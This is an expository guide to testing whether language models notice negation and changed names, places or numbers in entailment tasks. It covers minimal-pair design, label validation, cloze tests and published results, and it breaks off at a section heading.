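# Testing whether language models notice negation and changed entities when they judge entailment

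## What an entailment test asks and how copying can pass it

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how one sentence relates to another. Each test item pairs a *premise*, which is taken as true, with a *hypothesis* to judge against it. Given the premise, the answer is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true, *contradiction* if it cannot be true, and *neutral* if it could be either true or false. For the premise "Ana was born in Lisbon", three hypotheses cover the three cases.

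| Hypothesis | True label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana was born in Lisbon | entailment | It repeats the premise. |
| Ana was not born in Lisbon | contradiction | It denies the premise. |
| Marta was born in Lisbon | neutral | The premise gives no information about Marta. |

The *true label* is the correct relation for a pair. Adding "not", or putting "Marta" for "Ana", alters a single word and changes the label, while every other word stays where it was. (Some tests offer only two answers, entailed and not entailed, and so lump the denial together with the Marta sentence.)

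That "must" can be read more or less strictly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) contrasts the textbook definition, under which the truth of the premise guarantees the truth of the hypothesis, with "entailment by democracy", the looser sort that datasets collect from ordinary people's judgements. The best-known dataset of the looser sort is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, with about 570,000 pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how crowd workers read the caption of a photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false. Workers then judged about a tenth of the pairs again, which gave five labels for each. At least three of the five labels agreed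 on 98% of those pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%, and agreement was weakest on neutral pairs. Plain sentences like the Ana pairs are good for testing because they meet the strict definition, so a wrong answer can't be put down to a difference of opinion.

They do assume that a repeated name refers to the same person. If the two sentences are about different Anas, the denial is neutral. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, and are neutral if they describe two. Always assuming a shared event doesn't solve the problem, because a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court would then contradict one about somebody's lunch. SNLI mostly avoids the problem because both captions describe the same photo.

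The assumption fails more often when the premise comes from a search. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) paired claims with retrieved Wikipedia sentences, most of them irrelevant, and tested a model trained on five standard datasets on the 1,143 pairs. About 84% of the model's contradiction verdicts were wrong. The sample was hard because they drew it from pairs on which an earlier entailment model had already answered "entailment" or "contradiction", but the result is still a good reason to state the same-person rule in the instructions.

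### How a model gives its answer

A language model assigns probabilities to words, and how to ask it an entailment question depends on which words it can use as context. A masked model, such as BERT, learns to predict hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. A left-to-right model, the kind behind most chat assistants, predicts each word from the words before it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats left-to-right prediction as the special case of masking in which the predicted word and everything to its right are hidden.

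The position of the blank affects which words a model can use to fill it. If the premise comes first and the hypothesis reads "____ was born in Lisbon", a masked model can use "was born in Lisbon" to predict the name, but a left-to-right model has only the premise. If the blank comes at the end, as in "Ana was not born in ____", both kinds of model can use almost the same words. A test of this form is called a *blank-filling test* (or cloze test), and the word the model gives the highest probability is its *top prediction*.

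To get a label from a masked model, Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, put the two sentences in a pattern with one blank and let chosen words stand for the labels. In their example, "Mia likes pie? ____, Mia hates pie.", the tester compares the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" in the blank; "Maybe" can stand for neutral. *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) describes a newer masked model, ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, that also classifies by filling in a blank. With a left-to-right model, the tester can write the question out. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, gave the premise, then the hypothesis as a question, then "True, False, or Neither?", and took the continuation as the answer.

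The tester can also train a classifier on labelled pairs, with one output for each relation, but the verdict still depends on how those outputs are used. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) used such a classifier to check scientific claims against five retrieved sentences each. Its rule ignored the neutral output and rescaled the entailment and contradiction scores to add up to 1. A claim was marked "not enough evidence" only if neither rescaled score reached 0.52, so the two had to be almost equal. Of the 1,025 claims that truly lacked evidence, the system marked 978 as supported or contradicted. The rule probably caused much of this error, so the number is weak evidence about the classifier itself.

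### Three failures that look alike

It is common to hear that a model "ignores negation", and the phrase covers at least three different things.

A model can also repeat a fact from memory, with no premise to copy from. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave BERT the sentence "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ____" and its top prediction was "Moscow". With "was not born", the top prediction was still "Moscow", at the same probability. Newer models still do this. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions with and without a negation. A good reply to "What is not the capital of Spain?", for example, would be a city other than Madrid. When the models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated question in 37–71%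 of cases. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-5.6 Luna kept its answer about 45% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 34%.

A model can also copy its answer from the premise. After "Ana was born in Lisbon", a model with no stored information about Ana can still complete "Ana was not born in ____" with "Lisbon", because the word is in the text. Language models generally tend to copy. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that tokens already in the prompt get higher scores, even if they are random. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same for whole sentences, including false ones, across 26 models.

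Truong and colleagues separated copying from memory. They had left-to-right models complete statements such as "An expectorant isn't a type of", and the models gave fairly few of the listed wrong answers. Putting "An expectorant is a type of medicine" in front made the wrong answers much more common. Masking the word "expectorant" in both sentences made them more common still, even though the models then had no subject to recall facts about.

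Another error is false entailment, where a model wrongly labels one sentence as following from another. Mitra, Shrivastava and Baral (2019), in *Understanding Roles and Entities*, found that models trained on SNLI judged that "John went to the kitchen" entails "Peter went to the kitchen". ESIM, a neural model built for this task, did so with 82% confidence. BERT reached about 92% accuracy on its SNLI training pairs but only 8% on a test set made by changing names and numbers. Memorized facts are unlikely to explain the error about John and Peter, since there are no facts on record about either of them and the task doesn't require the model to fill in a word.

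A plausible cause is a *shortcut*, a surface cue that gives the right answer on some items without any check of whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The obvious cue is shared words. Five of the six words in "Ana was not born in Lisbon" occur in the premise, as do four of the five in "Marta was born in Lisbon". A rule that answers "entailment" whenever three quarters of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise therefore gets the plain repetition right, but it also wrongly labels the denial and the Marta sentence as entailed.

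### Why evidence of one is not yet evidence of another

Measuring only the easiest of the three failures is not enough to establish the other two. All three can come from a model that takes too little account of "not" or of a name, but when researchers measure two of them together, one can occur without the other.

Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial language of 200 subjects and 20 adjectives, with as many negative sentences as positive ones. For some subjects, the training data included only the positive or only the negative sentences, and the model had to infer the rest. It filled in the blanks in those missing sentences with 20% accuracy. After further training to classify sentences as true or false, it classified every one correctly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier had labelled examples to learn from and every false sentence was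 a true one with "not" added or removed. But a tester who looked only at the blank-filling results would have wrongly concluded that this model could not learn negation.

It happens in the other direction too. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, trained BERT on pairs in which a negated sentence follows its affirmative original, and penalised it for putting the original word in the negated blank. That is training against copying. Errors on negated factual statements with no premise fell from about 9% to 4% on average, so the benefit did reach memory. It barely reached the labels: after the usual training on SNLI, accuracy on SNLI pairs containing negation moved from 44.18% to 45.96%. (On RTE, a much smaller dataset, it rose by nine points, so the transfer isn't always nil.)

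In the GPT-Neo family that Truong and colleagues tested, larger models did worse at completing negated facts. Liu and Chu found that sentences already in the prompt influence models less as the models grow. These opposite trends are a further hint that the two failures may not track each other, although the studies used different models and measures and may not be directly comparable.

Part of the gap comes from how the models are questioned. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities the same models gave to the words themselves. The answers were generally a poorer guide to the models' abilities, and Hu and Levy warn that failing such questions does not prove a model lacks the ability. A model can also react to "not" and still answer wrongly, as Zhou,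 Zhou and colleagues (2026) found for open models in *How Language Models Process Negation*.

### What happens when the test hides "Lisbon"

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model understands the three relations. The premise is "Ana was born in Lisbon". The tester hides the last word of each hypothesis and counts how often the model recovers it. This seems reasonable because masked models are trained to recover hidden words. A model that only copies the city from the premise scores as follows.

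| Hypothesis with the word hidden | True label | Hidden word | Copied word | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana was born in ____ | entailment | Lisbon | Lisbon | right |
| Ana was not born in ____ | contradiction | Lisbon | Lisbon | right |
| Marta was born in ____ | neutral | Lisbon | Lisbon | right |

A model that copies the relevant word from the premise scores 100%. It gives the same word in every row, so nobody could identify the contradiction from its answers, and the perfect score doesn't show whether it can tell the relations apart. The *copy rate* is the share of items in which the top prediction repeats the relevant word of the premise. In this test the hidden word is always that word, so the recovery score and the copy rate are the same.

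The problem is worse for a model that does take the premise into account. Suppose it completes each hypothesis so as to make it true. In the entailment row it writes "Lisbon". In the contradiction row it writes some other city, perhaps "Porto", which is sensible but marked wrong. In the Marta row the premise doesn't help, so it writes "Lisbon" only with some probability *q*. With equal numbers of each kind of row, its expected score is (1 + 0 + *q*)/3, which is close to a third if *q* is small, so the test would rank the copier far above it.

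People now use entailment judgements to check summaries against their sources, retrieved passages against one another and claims against evidence. The dangerous errors in these uses often keep nearly all of the original wording. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that the bad summaries an entailment model missed differed from faithful ones by a single altered fact, which lay beyond the point where the source text was cut off. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026) found that a gpt-4o-mini judge typically missed conflicts between passages that were identical except for one name or number, mentioning the difference but treating it as immaterial.

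Reversing the scoring, so that every repeated "Lisbon" counts as an error, doesn't fix the test. In the entailment row "Lisbon" is the right word, so a copier and a careful model give the same answer. In the Marta row it is neither right nor wrong, since Marta may have been born there too. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) make the same point in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* about their own items with a changed name, where repetition is neither forbidden nor required. Only the contradiction row can have a wrong answer, and which answer is wrong depends on the task. If the model has to write something true, "Lisbon" is the one city it must avoid, but if it has to contradict the premise, "Lisbon" is the right word. A label-conditioned test can specify the task, which the blank sentence alone doesn't, by giving the model the relation before it fills the blank.

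## Write pairs that differ only in a negation or an entity

A test can distinguish a model that copies from one that reads carefully only on items where the two would answer differently. The simplest way to get such items is to take a sentence with clear consequences, change one thing in it, and work out how that affects the true label. The original and edited versions form a *minimal pair*, two test items that differ in only one respect. When a model answers one correctly and the other wrongly, the edit is the likely cause, because nothing else changed.

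For a hand-made test the procedure is short:

1. Write a premise that states one fact about a named person, place or thing, such as "Ana was born in Lisbon".
2. Repeat it word for word as a hypothesis. The true label is entailment.
3. Make one edit to that hypothesis, and note the true label and the reason for it before running any model.
4. Show the pairs, without the labels, to at least two people who did not write them. Settle or drop every pair on which they disagree with each other or with the notes.

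The repeated sentence serves as a control. A model that answers "contradiction" to everything gets all the negated items right, and only the unedited ones reveal the problem. A single edit can change more than one word. "Was born" needs only "not", but most English verbs need "did not" or "does not" and a different ending.

### Changing an entity can give any of the three labels

Changing an entity doesn't always make a sentence false. Here are three edits to the same word in "Ana was born in Lisbon".

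| Hypothesis | True label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana was born in Porto | contradiction | A person has one birthplace, and Porto is another city. |
| Ana was born in Portugal | entailment | Lisbon is in Portugal. |
| Ana was born in Alfama | neutral | Alfama is one district of Lisbon, and she may have been born in another. |

The Portugal and Alfama items depend on geographical facts that the premise doesn't supply, so a model could fail them because it lacks those facts. A tester who only wants to know whether the model notices the changed word should leave these items out or add the facts to the premise.

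The label depends on whether both sentences could be true together. Changing Ana's birthplace produces a contradiction because she can have only one. Changing her name to Marta makes the label neutral because two people can share a birthplace. Changing a number usually produces a contradiction, because a quantity has one value at a time.

Mitra and colleagues, whose models confused John with Peter, built a large test set on this principle. They took sentences from bAbI, a collection of simple artificial stories, and replaced each person's name with a placeholder, so that "Mary moved to the hallway" became "personX moved to the hallway". This reduced the 40,814 sentences with one name to 398 templates. They then filled the templates from a list of 15 gender-neutral names, such as Kendall and Peyton. Two sentences with the same name made an entailment pair, and two with different names made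 a neutral pair. The training and test sets shared no templates or names, so a model could not pass by memorising either.

For longer and more varied sentences, they took 945 templates that mention a person, city or country from a corpus annotated with Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation for sentence meaning. In one pair, Dublin defies international pressure over its nuclear program in the premise, and Shanghai does so in the hypothesis. The label is neutral because both cities could have done so.

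Mitra and colleagues labelled pairs with changed numbers and dates by hand, as neutral or contradiction. If a state pays 35 dirams a day for each patient in a clinic, it doesn't pay 62, so that pair is a contradiction. A changed date may not contradict the original, because some events happen more than once. A changed number may not either, because a plant that produces five megawatts also produces four, if "four" means "at least four". Raising a number is therefore safer than lowering it. Mitra and colleagues also changed some digits to words, as in "4 megawatts" against "five megawatts", where a model cannot simply compare the characters.

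Their other set swaps roles. They used VerbNet, a dictionary of English verbs that lists what kinds of thing can fill each role, to find 646 verbs that allow the same kind of entity in two roles, such as "lend". They then wrote pairs that differ only in word order, like "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle" and "Peyton lent Kendall a bicycle". They labelled every swapped pair neutral, which works for lending because each could have lent the other a bicycle. The label would be wrong for a relation that runs only one way, such as "is the mother of". Some of the automatic swaps are also nonsense. One premise reads "Many kinds of power plant have been used to drive propellers", and its hypothesis has the propellers driving the power plants, which a reader could fairly call false rather than neutral.

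### Making the swaps by program

Writing thousands of swaps by hand is impractical, and recent methods show what errors programs can make. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of errors in machine translation, replaces a name with another of the same type, such as one city with another, from a pool collected in advance. The program finds the word by its position, so it cannot change another occurrence or part of a longer word. When it swaps subject and object, it skips pronouns, because the wrong case ("him" as a subject) would reveal the edit from the grammar alone.

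Replacing a repeated name can also cause problems. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) replaces every mention of an entity, which keeps the passage consistent, but changing "Chicago" to "Amritsar" throughout produced "the Amritsar White Sox" and "Amritsar, Illinois". A model might reject such sentences only because they look odd.

A language model can also propose the replacements. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) prompts a model to do this, but its worked example changes the date, the country, the name of the military operation and the president all at once. That may suit a study of conflicting evidence, but it isn't a minimal pair, because if the tested model's verdict changed, nobody could tell which replacement caused it.

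When a test swaps roles, a control that rewords the sentence but keeps the roles is worth adding. The label should stay the same, so a model that reacts to any change of word order will get the control wrong. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) edits each sentence in four ways, changing the roles, the grammatical structure, both or neither. The study compares models' internal representations, not entailment labels, but an entailment test can use the same design.

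### What happened to models trained on SNLI

Mitra and colleagues tested three existing models on their sets. Two of them, DecAtt and ESIM, are older neural networks that compare the premise and hypothesis word by word. They trained each model first on SNLI alone, then again on SNLI plus examples from the new set. The table gives accuracy on test pairs that the models had not seen.

| Model | Training data | Changed names | Swapped roles |
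|---|---|---|---|
| DecAtt | SNLI | 59.34% | 54.62% |
| DecAtt | SNLI and similar examples | 88.43% | 75.12% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 33.59% | 53.96% |
| ESIM | SNLI and similar examples | 51.96% | 87.33% |
| BERT | SNLI | 8.37% | 20.81% |
| BERT | SNLI and similar examples | 80.55% | 72.15% |

BERT, the strongest of the three on SNLI, was the worst here. The sets also contain pairs of identical sentences labelled entailment, so some of its 8.37% score may come from pairs that a model can get right by matching words. Training on the added examples raised its score to 80.55% and barely changed its accuracy on SNLI, which was 89.17% afterwards.

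Mitra and colleagues attribute the failure to how these networks represent words. Each word becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and names such as "John" and "Peter" get very similar vectors. DecAtt and ESIM score each premise word against each hypothesis word by multiplying their vectors. If the vectors for "Kendall" and "Peyton" are nearly the same, comparing "Kendall moved to the hallway" with "Peyton moved to the hallway" produces almost the same grid of scores as comparing a sentence with itself, and the network has learned to answer "entailment" for that grid.

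To test the idea, they added a check on spelling. The new score for two words is λ*e* + (1 − λ)*s*, where *e* is the original score, and *s* is zero when the words are spelled differently and a fixed positive weight when they match. The network learns to set λ, the weight on the original vector-based score, from the types of the two words (name, number, date or other). After training on the changed-name examples, ESIM scored 92.61% with this check and 51.96% without it. DecAtt's score rose from 88.43% to 96.14%.

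Without those examples, the check did not help ESIM (33.08% against 33.59%), and DecAtt did worse with it. So a network that can detect that two names differ must still learn that the difference matters. The explanation also fits BERT less directly, since BERT processes both sentences together and has no separate comparison layer of this kind. Extra examples alone corrected most of BERT's errors.

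### Entity swaps in 2025 and 2026

Few recent entailment tests rely on changed names. Most swaps appear in claim checking, where a model decides whether a text supports a claim, and the most careful of these change numbers.

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) edited the numbers in real claims that fact-checkers had already judged. Some edits keep the label and others flip it. For example, changing "25 percent" to "between 20 and 30 percent" keeps a true claim true, while changing it to "between 30 and 40 percent" makes the claim false. They flipped labels only from true to false, because a false claim may still be false for other reasons after its number is corrected. They also checked the edited claims by hand and removed the invalid ones. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-5 rejected 89% of the true claims in which a random number had replaced the real one. However, it accepted only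 76% of the same claims before any edit, so part of its success may come from a tendency to answer "false".

Aarnes and Setty (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*. GPT-5.4 Pro got 74% of the label-flipping edits right. The average is misleading, though, because one of the six edits replaces the number with "#" signs and counts the claim as false, when a reader could reasonably call it incomplete instead. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 17% on those items and 39% on another unusual edit, which turns a percentage negative. On the four edits that put a wrong number in the claim, it scored about 90%.

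The same study found a collapse like BERT's in a modern model. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained only on unedited claims, correctly judged 96% of the original true claims but only 9% of the edits that flipped the label. When it was trained on edited claims as well, it judged 98% of those edits correctly. The first version had presumably learned what true claims tend to look like and seldom compared the number in a claim with the evidence.

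The clearest recent result for names and places comes from *Beyond Questions* (2026), which tested a judging model on altered facts from Wikipedia. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, and the object was replaced with one that belongs to another subject under the same relation. With Ana, that would be "Ana was born in Porto". The judge accepted only 2.2% of the 3,065 altered facts, and a few of those may have been true by accident. A lighter model did less well in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, missing fluent errors such as a wrong founding city for the department store chain Belk and a wrong film director.

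The weaker entity scores in *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) are limited evidence that models miss changed entities. GPT-5 got 57% of the entity errors right and GPT-4.1 got 76%, but the models had to name the type of error, not just notice one. The entity class also includes phrases that were shortened too much, such as "net revenue" for "net revenue attributable to the parent company". The published percentages are consistent with a class of only 21 items, in which case the two models differ by four answers.

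Results for entities and negations belong in separate columns. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of altered scientific answers, has models correct swapped entities but not negations, because current models undid negations almost perfectly in preliminary tests. Restoring an entity is harder because the model has to know the right one, not just remove a word.

### Negations that change the label and negations that do not

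A negation in a test example doesn't always affect the correct label. The premise "A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton" entails the hypothesis "A man is doing things with a baton", and it still would if the man had a shirt on. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, call a negation important if removing it changes the correct label, and unimportant otherwise.

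They examined 100 pairs containing negation from each of three standard datasets. The negation was unimportant in 48% of the pairs from SNLI, 52% from MNLI (a similar dataset with longer and more varied texts) and 76% from RTE (an older, smaller one with two-way answers). Among neutral pairs, the share was 93% in SNLI and 83% in MNLI. A model can therefore score well on pairs containing negation while ignoring the negation wherever it doesn't affect the label.

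*An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) shows how unimportant negations can hide a model's failures on important ones. On a dataset that asks whether a text answers a question, the model RoBERTa scored 0.91 on items with negation and 0.93 on items without, where 1 is perfect. In a sample of the items with negation, it scored 0.92 when the negation was unimportant and 0.67 when it was important. Nearly 98% of the negations in the dataset were unimportant, so the failures on important ones barely lowered the overall score.

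To get more negations that matter, annotators for the 2020 study took 500 pairs from each dataset and added "not" to the main verb of the premise and of the hypothesis. Combining the old and new sentences gave three negated versions of each pair (negation in the premise, in the hypothesis, or in both), 4,500 in all. The team replaced about 5% of the original pairs because of problems. Two people then labelled each new pair independently, and a third settled disagreements.

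They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p* is the share of pairs on which two people agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, kappa is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa was 0.85 for the pairs from RTE, 0.81 for those from SNLI and 0.72 for those from MNLI.

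When RoBERTa was trained on the original data, its accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary SNLI pairs to 51.9% on the negated ones, below the 56.5% it would have scored by always giving the most common label. On MNLI, its accuracy fell from 87.9% to 66.7%. Adding 70% of the negated pairs to the training data raised its accuracy on the rest by 23 points for SNLI but only about three for MNLI.

Those models date from 2019, and results have since improved. Westhelle and Moreira (2026), in *NegNLI-BR*, built a Portuguese entailment test around the distinction between important and unimportant negations and ran a range of recent open models on it. Many of the models, including smaller ones, handled negation effectively. They also measured how much a negation alters a model's internal representations. Important negations had a stable effect, distinct from that of unimportant negations or filler words,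 so these models evidently register more than the presence of the word "not". Training after pretraining generally strengthened the effect.

A current model could plausibly score near-perfectly on plain negated pairs, even if it gives the same answer after "not" is added to a question. Results may also vary by language. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (Vrabcova et al., 2025) provides multilingual entailment pairs that differ in negation.

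Combining "not" with a change of entity makes harder items. "Ana was born in Lisbon" entails "Ana was born in Portugal", and the reverse is neutral. Adding "not" to both sentences flips the direction of entailment. "Ana was not born in Portugal" entails "Ana was not born in Lisbon", but the reverse is neutral because she may have been born elsewhere in Portugal.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, built 2,678 such pairs by hand, swapping a word for a broader or narrower one, such as "plants" and "flowers". They used each pair of sentences in both orders, so half the labels are entailment and half neutral. BERT trained on SNLI scored 94.4% on the pairs without "not" and 2.2% on those with it, the pattern expected if it ignored "not". Training on some of the negated pairs largely fixed this, even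 for words it had not seen under "not", so the failure came at least partly from gaps in SNLI.

### Where labels come into dispute

You can compute the labels of negated pairs from the labels of the originals only when "not" denies the whole hypothesis. Entailment and contradiction then change places, and neutral stays neutral. For example, if the premise leaves open whether Marta was born in Lisbon, "Marta was born in Lisbon" and "Marta was not born in Lisbon" are both neutral.

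Often, though, "not" denies only part of the sentence, which linguists call its scope. Given the usual premise, "Ana, who has a brother, was born in Lisbon" is neutral, because nothing is known about a brother. Adding "not" before "born" makes it a contradiction, because the brother is outside the scope and the birthplace is now wrong. Negating a neutral hypothesis can therefore leave it neutral or make it false. "Ana was not born in Lisbon in 1990" is harder to label, since some readers take it to deny the year and others the city.

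The hand labels of Hossain and colleagues fit this. Of their MNLI pairs with "not" only in the hypothesis, 47.6% were contradictions, 28.4% neutral and 24.0% entailments. Under the simple rule, the split would be about even, because they drew the pairs from a dataset with roughly equal numbers of each label. Negations that don't cover the whole hypothesis would produce this kind of skew, by turning some neutral pairs into contradictions and some contradictions into neutral pairs.

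The effect of negating the premise is even less predictable. One of their premises states that two people are working on computers, which entails that they are near the computers. If the two are *not* working on computers, they may or may not be near them, so the label is neutral. But in a pair built the same way, the annotators judged that "Tropical Storm Debby is not blamed for several deaths across the Caribbean" entails "A tropical storm has not caused loss of life". It doesn't under the strict definition, because some other storm may have killed people, or Debby may have killed people without being blamed. Two annotators and an adjudicator still let this label through, and their kappa of 0.85 doesn't rule out such errors, because annotators can agree on a wrong label.

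"Never" covers every occasion, whereas "not" may cover only one. "Ana was never in Lisbon" contradicts the premise that she was born there, but "Ana was not in Lisbon" may not, because it could be about last Tuesday only. The prefix "un-" often gives a word the opposite meaning, which is stronger than adding "not". An unpleasant film is not pleasant, but a film that is not pleasant may just be dull. In the dataset of film reviews that Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco studied, 42.3% of separate negative words such as "not" and "never" were important, compared with 23% of negative prefixes and suffixes. The two percentages were about equal in a dataset of common-sense questions. A test that mixes these forms should report results for each one separately.

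Premises about missing records are also easy to mislabel. Suppose the premise is "The register does not list Ana among the people born in Lisbon". "Ana was not born in Lisbon" follows if the register is complete and is neutral if it isn't. Treating the register as complete is an example of the *closed-world* assumption, under which whatever cannot be shown to be true counts as false. In ordinary entailment labeling, whatever the premise leaves out is undetermined.

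Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models can follow a stated reading of "not". They generated sets of rules such as "x is true if y is not true" and used logic programs to compute the correct answers under four formal readings. The readings differ when the rules are circular. For example, if *e* is true when *f* is not, and *f* is true when *e* is not, there are two consistent outcomes, one with *e* true and one with *f* true. Under one reading, *e* counts as true because it holds in at least one consistent outcome. Under another, it doesn't, because it would have to hold in every outcome. A third reading leaves *e* undefined, and the fourth searches for a proof step by step and never finishes.

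When the prompt stated the reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every item correctly. The three open models, all older and smaller, scored between 31% and 74% across models and readings. When the prompt named no reading, the first two models agreed on all 120 items. They gave a definite answer only if every consistent outcome supported it, and otherwise said the answer could not be determined. This policy matches none of the four readings. The rule sets are artificial and the main test used only one size, so perfect scores there don't guarantee perfect scores on legal or medical texts.

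For a simple entailment test, it matters more that all four readings treat a statement with no support as false. Given only the premise about Ana, "Marta was born in Lisbon" would be false under all four, but its label in an entailment test is neutral. A model that answers "false" may therefore be reading the premise correctly under a rule that the tester never excluded. The instructions to both the model and the people who check the labels should state which assumption applies.

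### A checklist for validating labels

Fluency and correctness need separate judgements, because how smoothly a sentence reads doesn't show whether its label is still correct. *MERGE* (2025), which replaces single words in existing entailment pairs, rates each result separately for fluency and for whether the original reasoning still holds. For example, "A man driving while at a restaurant" lost a point only for fluency. The checks below apply to every pair, whether a person or a program wrote it.

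- Compare the two versions word by word. If more than one thing changed, apart from the grammar that the edit requires, rewrite the pair.
- Try to describe a situation in which the premise is true and the hypothesis false, and another in which both are true. A neutral pair allows both, and each of the other labels allows only one.
- Say what would have to be true outside the premise for the label to hold. Put it in the premise or the instructions, or drop the pair.
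- For a changed name, place, number or date, ask whether the old and new values could both be correct.
- For a swapped role, ask whether the relation can run both ways, and whether the swapped sentence makes sense at all.
- For a negation, mark the words that it denies. Then remove it and label the pair again, to see whether it is important.
- Ask the checkers to label pairs in random order, without seeing the intended label or the other half of the minimal pair.
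- Calculate kappa separately for each type of edit, because easy negations can hide disagreement about names or dates.
- Read a sample of the pairs on which everyone agreed, and test them against the strict definition.
- Keep disputed pairs in a separate file with the reasons. If a model later "fails" on similar pairs, look there before blaming the model.

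## Test with a blank to fill

The simplest way to test a model on sentence pairs is to leave out one word and see what it fills in, because this requires neither training a classifier nor finding the right wording for a question. Researchers first did this with single sentences about well-known facts, compared the predictions with and without "not", and concluded that models largely ignore negation. Others then put a premise before the blank, so that the model no longer needed stored facts, and concluded that some of the same models understand negation. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups built and scored their items.

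### Facts with and without "not"

Kassner and Schütze started from LAMA, a collection of facts written as sentences with a word missing. The facts cover birthplaces, capitals, company owners and common knowledge. They negated each sentence, for example changing "Birds can ____" to "Birds cannot ____", which gave 42,867 negated statements. They then gave both versions to five models, including BERT-base and BERT-large, and measured how much the predictions changed.

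One measure was overlap, the share of pairs in which the top prediction stays the same. The other was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the whole list of candidate words. Rank the *n* words of the vocabulary by probability for each version, and let *d* be the difference between a word's two ranks. Then

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

which is 1 when the two orders are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a vocabulary held only four cities, and a model ranked them Lisbon, Porto, Faro, Braga for "Ana was born in ____". If "not" made Lisbon and Porto trade places, the squared differences would add up to 2, and ρ would be 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of words the same swap would leave ρ almost exactly at 1, although the model's answer had changed.

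The table gives both measures for BERT-large and for the larger of two versions of ELMo, an older network.

| Kind of fact | Statements | BERT-large, ρ | BERT-large, same top word | ELMo, ρ | ELMo, same top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 2,937 | 0.88 | 20.1% | 0.96 | 22.9% |
| Birth date | 1,825 | 0.57 | 0.3% | 0.91 | 7.5% |
| Place of death | 765 | 0.87 | 13.2% | 0.96 | 80.7% |
| One answer per subject, one subject per answer | 937 | 0.47 | 22.7% | 0.93 | 56.5% |
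| Many subjects share an answer | 20,006 | 0.85 | 45.0% | 0.96 | 89.4% |
| Many subjects, many answers | 13,096 | 0.89 | 54.2% | 0.96 | 80.5% |
| Common knowledge | 2,996 | 0.89 | 31.3% | 0.96 | 53.5% |
| Reworded quiz questions | 305 | 0.87 | 41.9% | 0.96 | 53.1% |

Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models hardly distinguish a sentence from its negation. The overlap figures support this better for ELMo than for BERT-large, whose top prediction changed in more than half the pairs in every group but one. Better evidence comes from a check they ran after a reviewer questioned the correlations. They compared pairs of affirmative sentences with different answers, such as "Einstein was born in ____" and "Newton was born in ____". In most groups, the rankings for these pairs were less alike than the rankings for a sentence and its negation.

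A changed top prediction doesn't prove much either. The 0.3% for birth dates is weak evidence that the models understood the negation, because "not born in" followed by a year is rare in print and the models often filled the blank with nonsense. Individual examples from BERT-large are mixed. It gave "Plato" a probability of about 22% after "Platonism is named after" and about 79% after "Platonism is not named after". For "Lexus is not owned by ____" it put "Ferrari" first instead of "Toyota", which is right. After "The capital of X is not" its top predictions were words like "listed" and "known". Kassner and Schütze accept these, because people write such sentences more often than they write that some capital is not Paris.

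They suspected that models handle negation badly because negated sentences are rare in training text. They tested this with an artificial language in which half the sentences contain "not". Its adjectives form ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad", and its subjects fall into ten groups whose members share the same properties. A model that has seen "*x* is good" should therefore be able to complete "*x* is not ____" with "bad". BERT reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had trained on. For sentences left out of training, the main results give 20%, but an appendix describes a plateau near 50%, which is chance level because half the adjectives fit any subject. Either way, the model memorised sentences without learning the rule that connects them. Making negation common was therefore not enough to teach the model that rule without labelled examples, at least in a language of 349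 words.

### One misleading word

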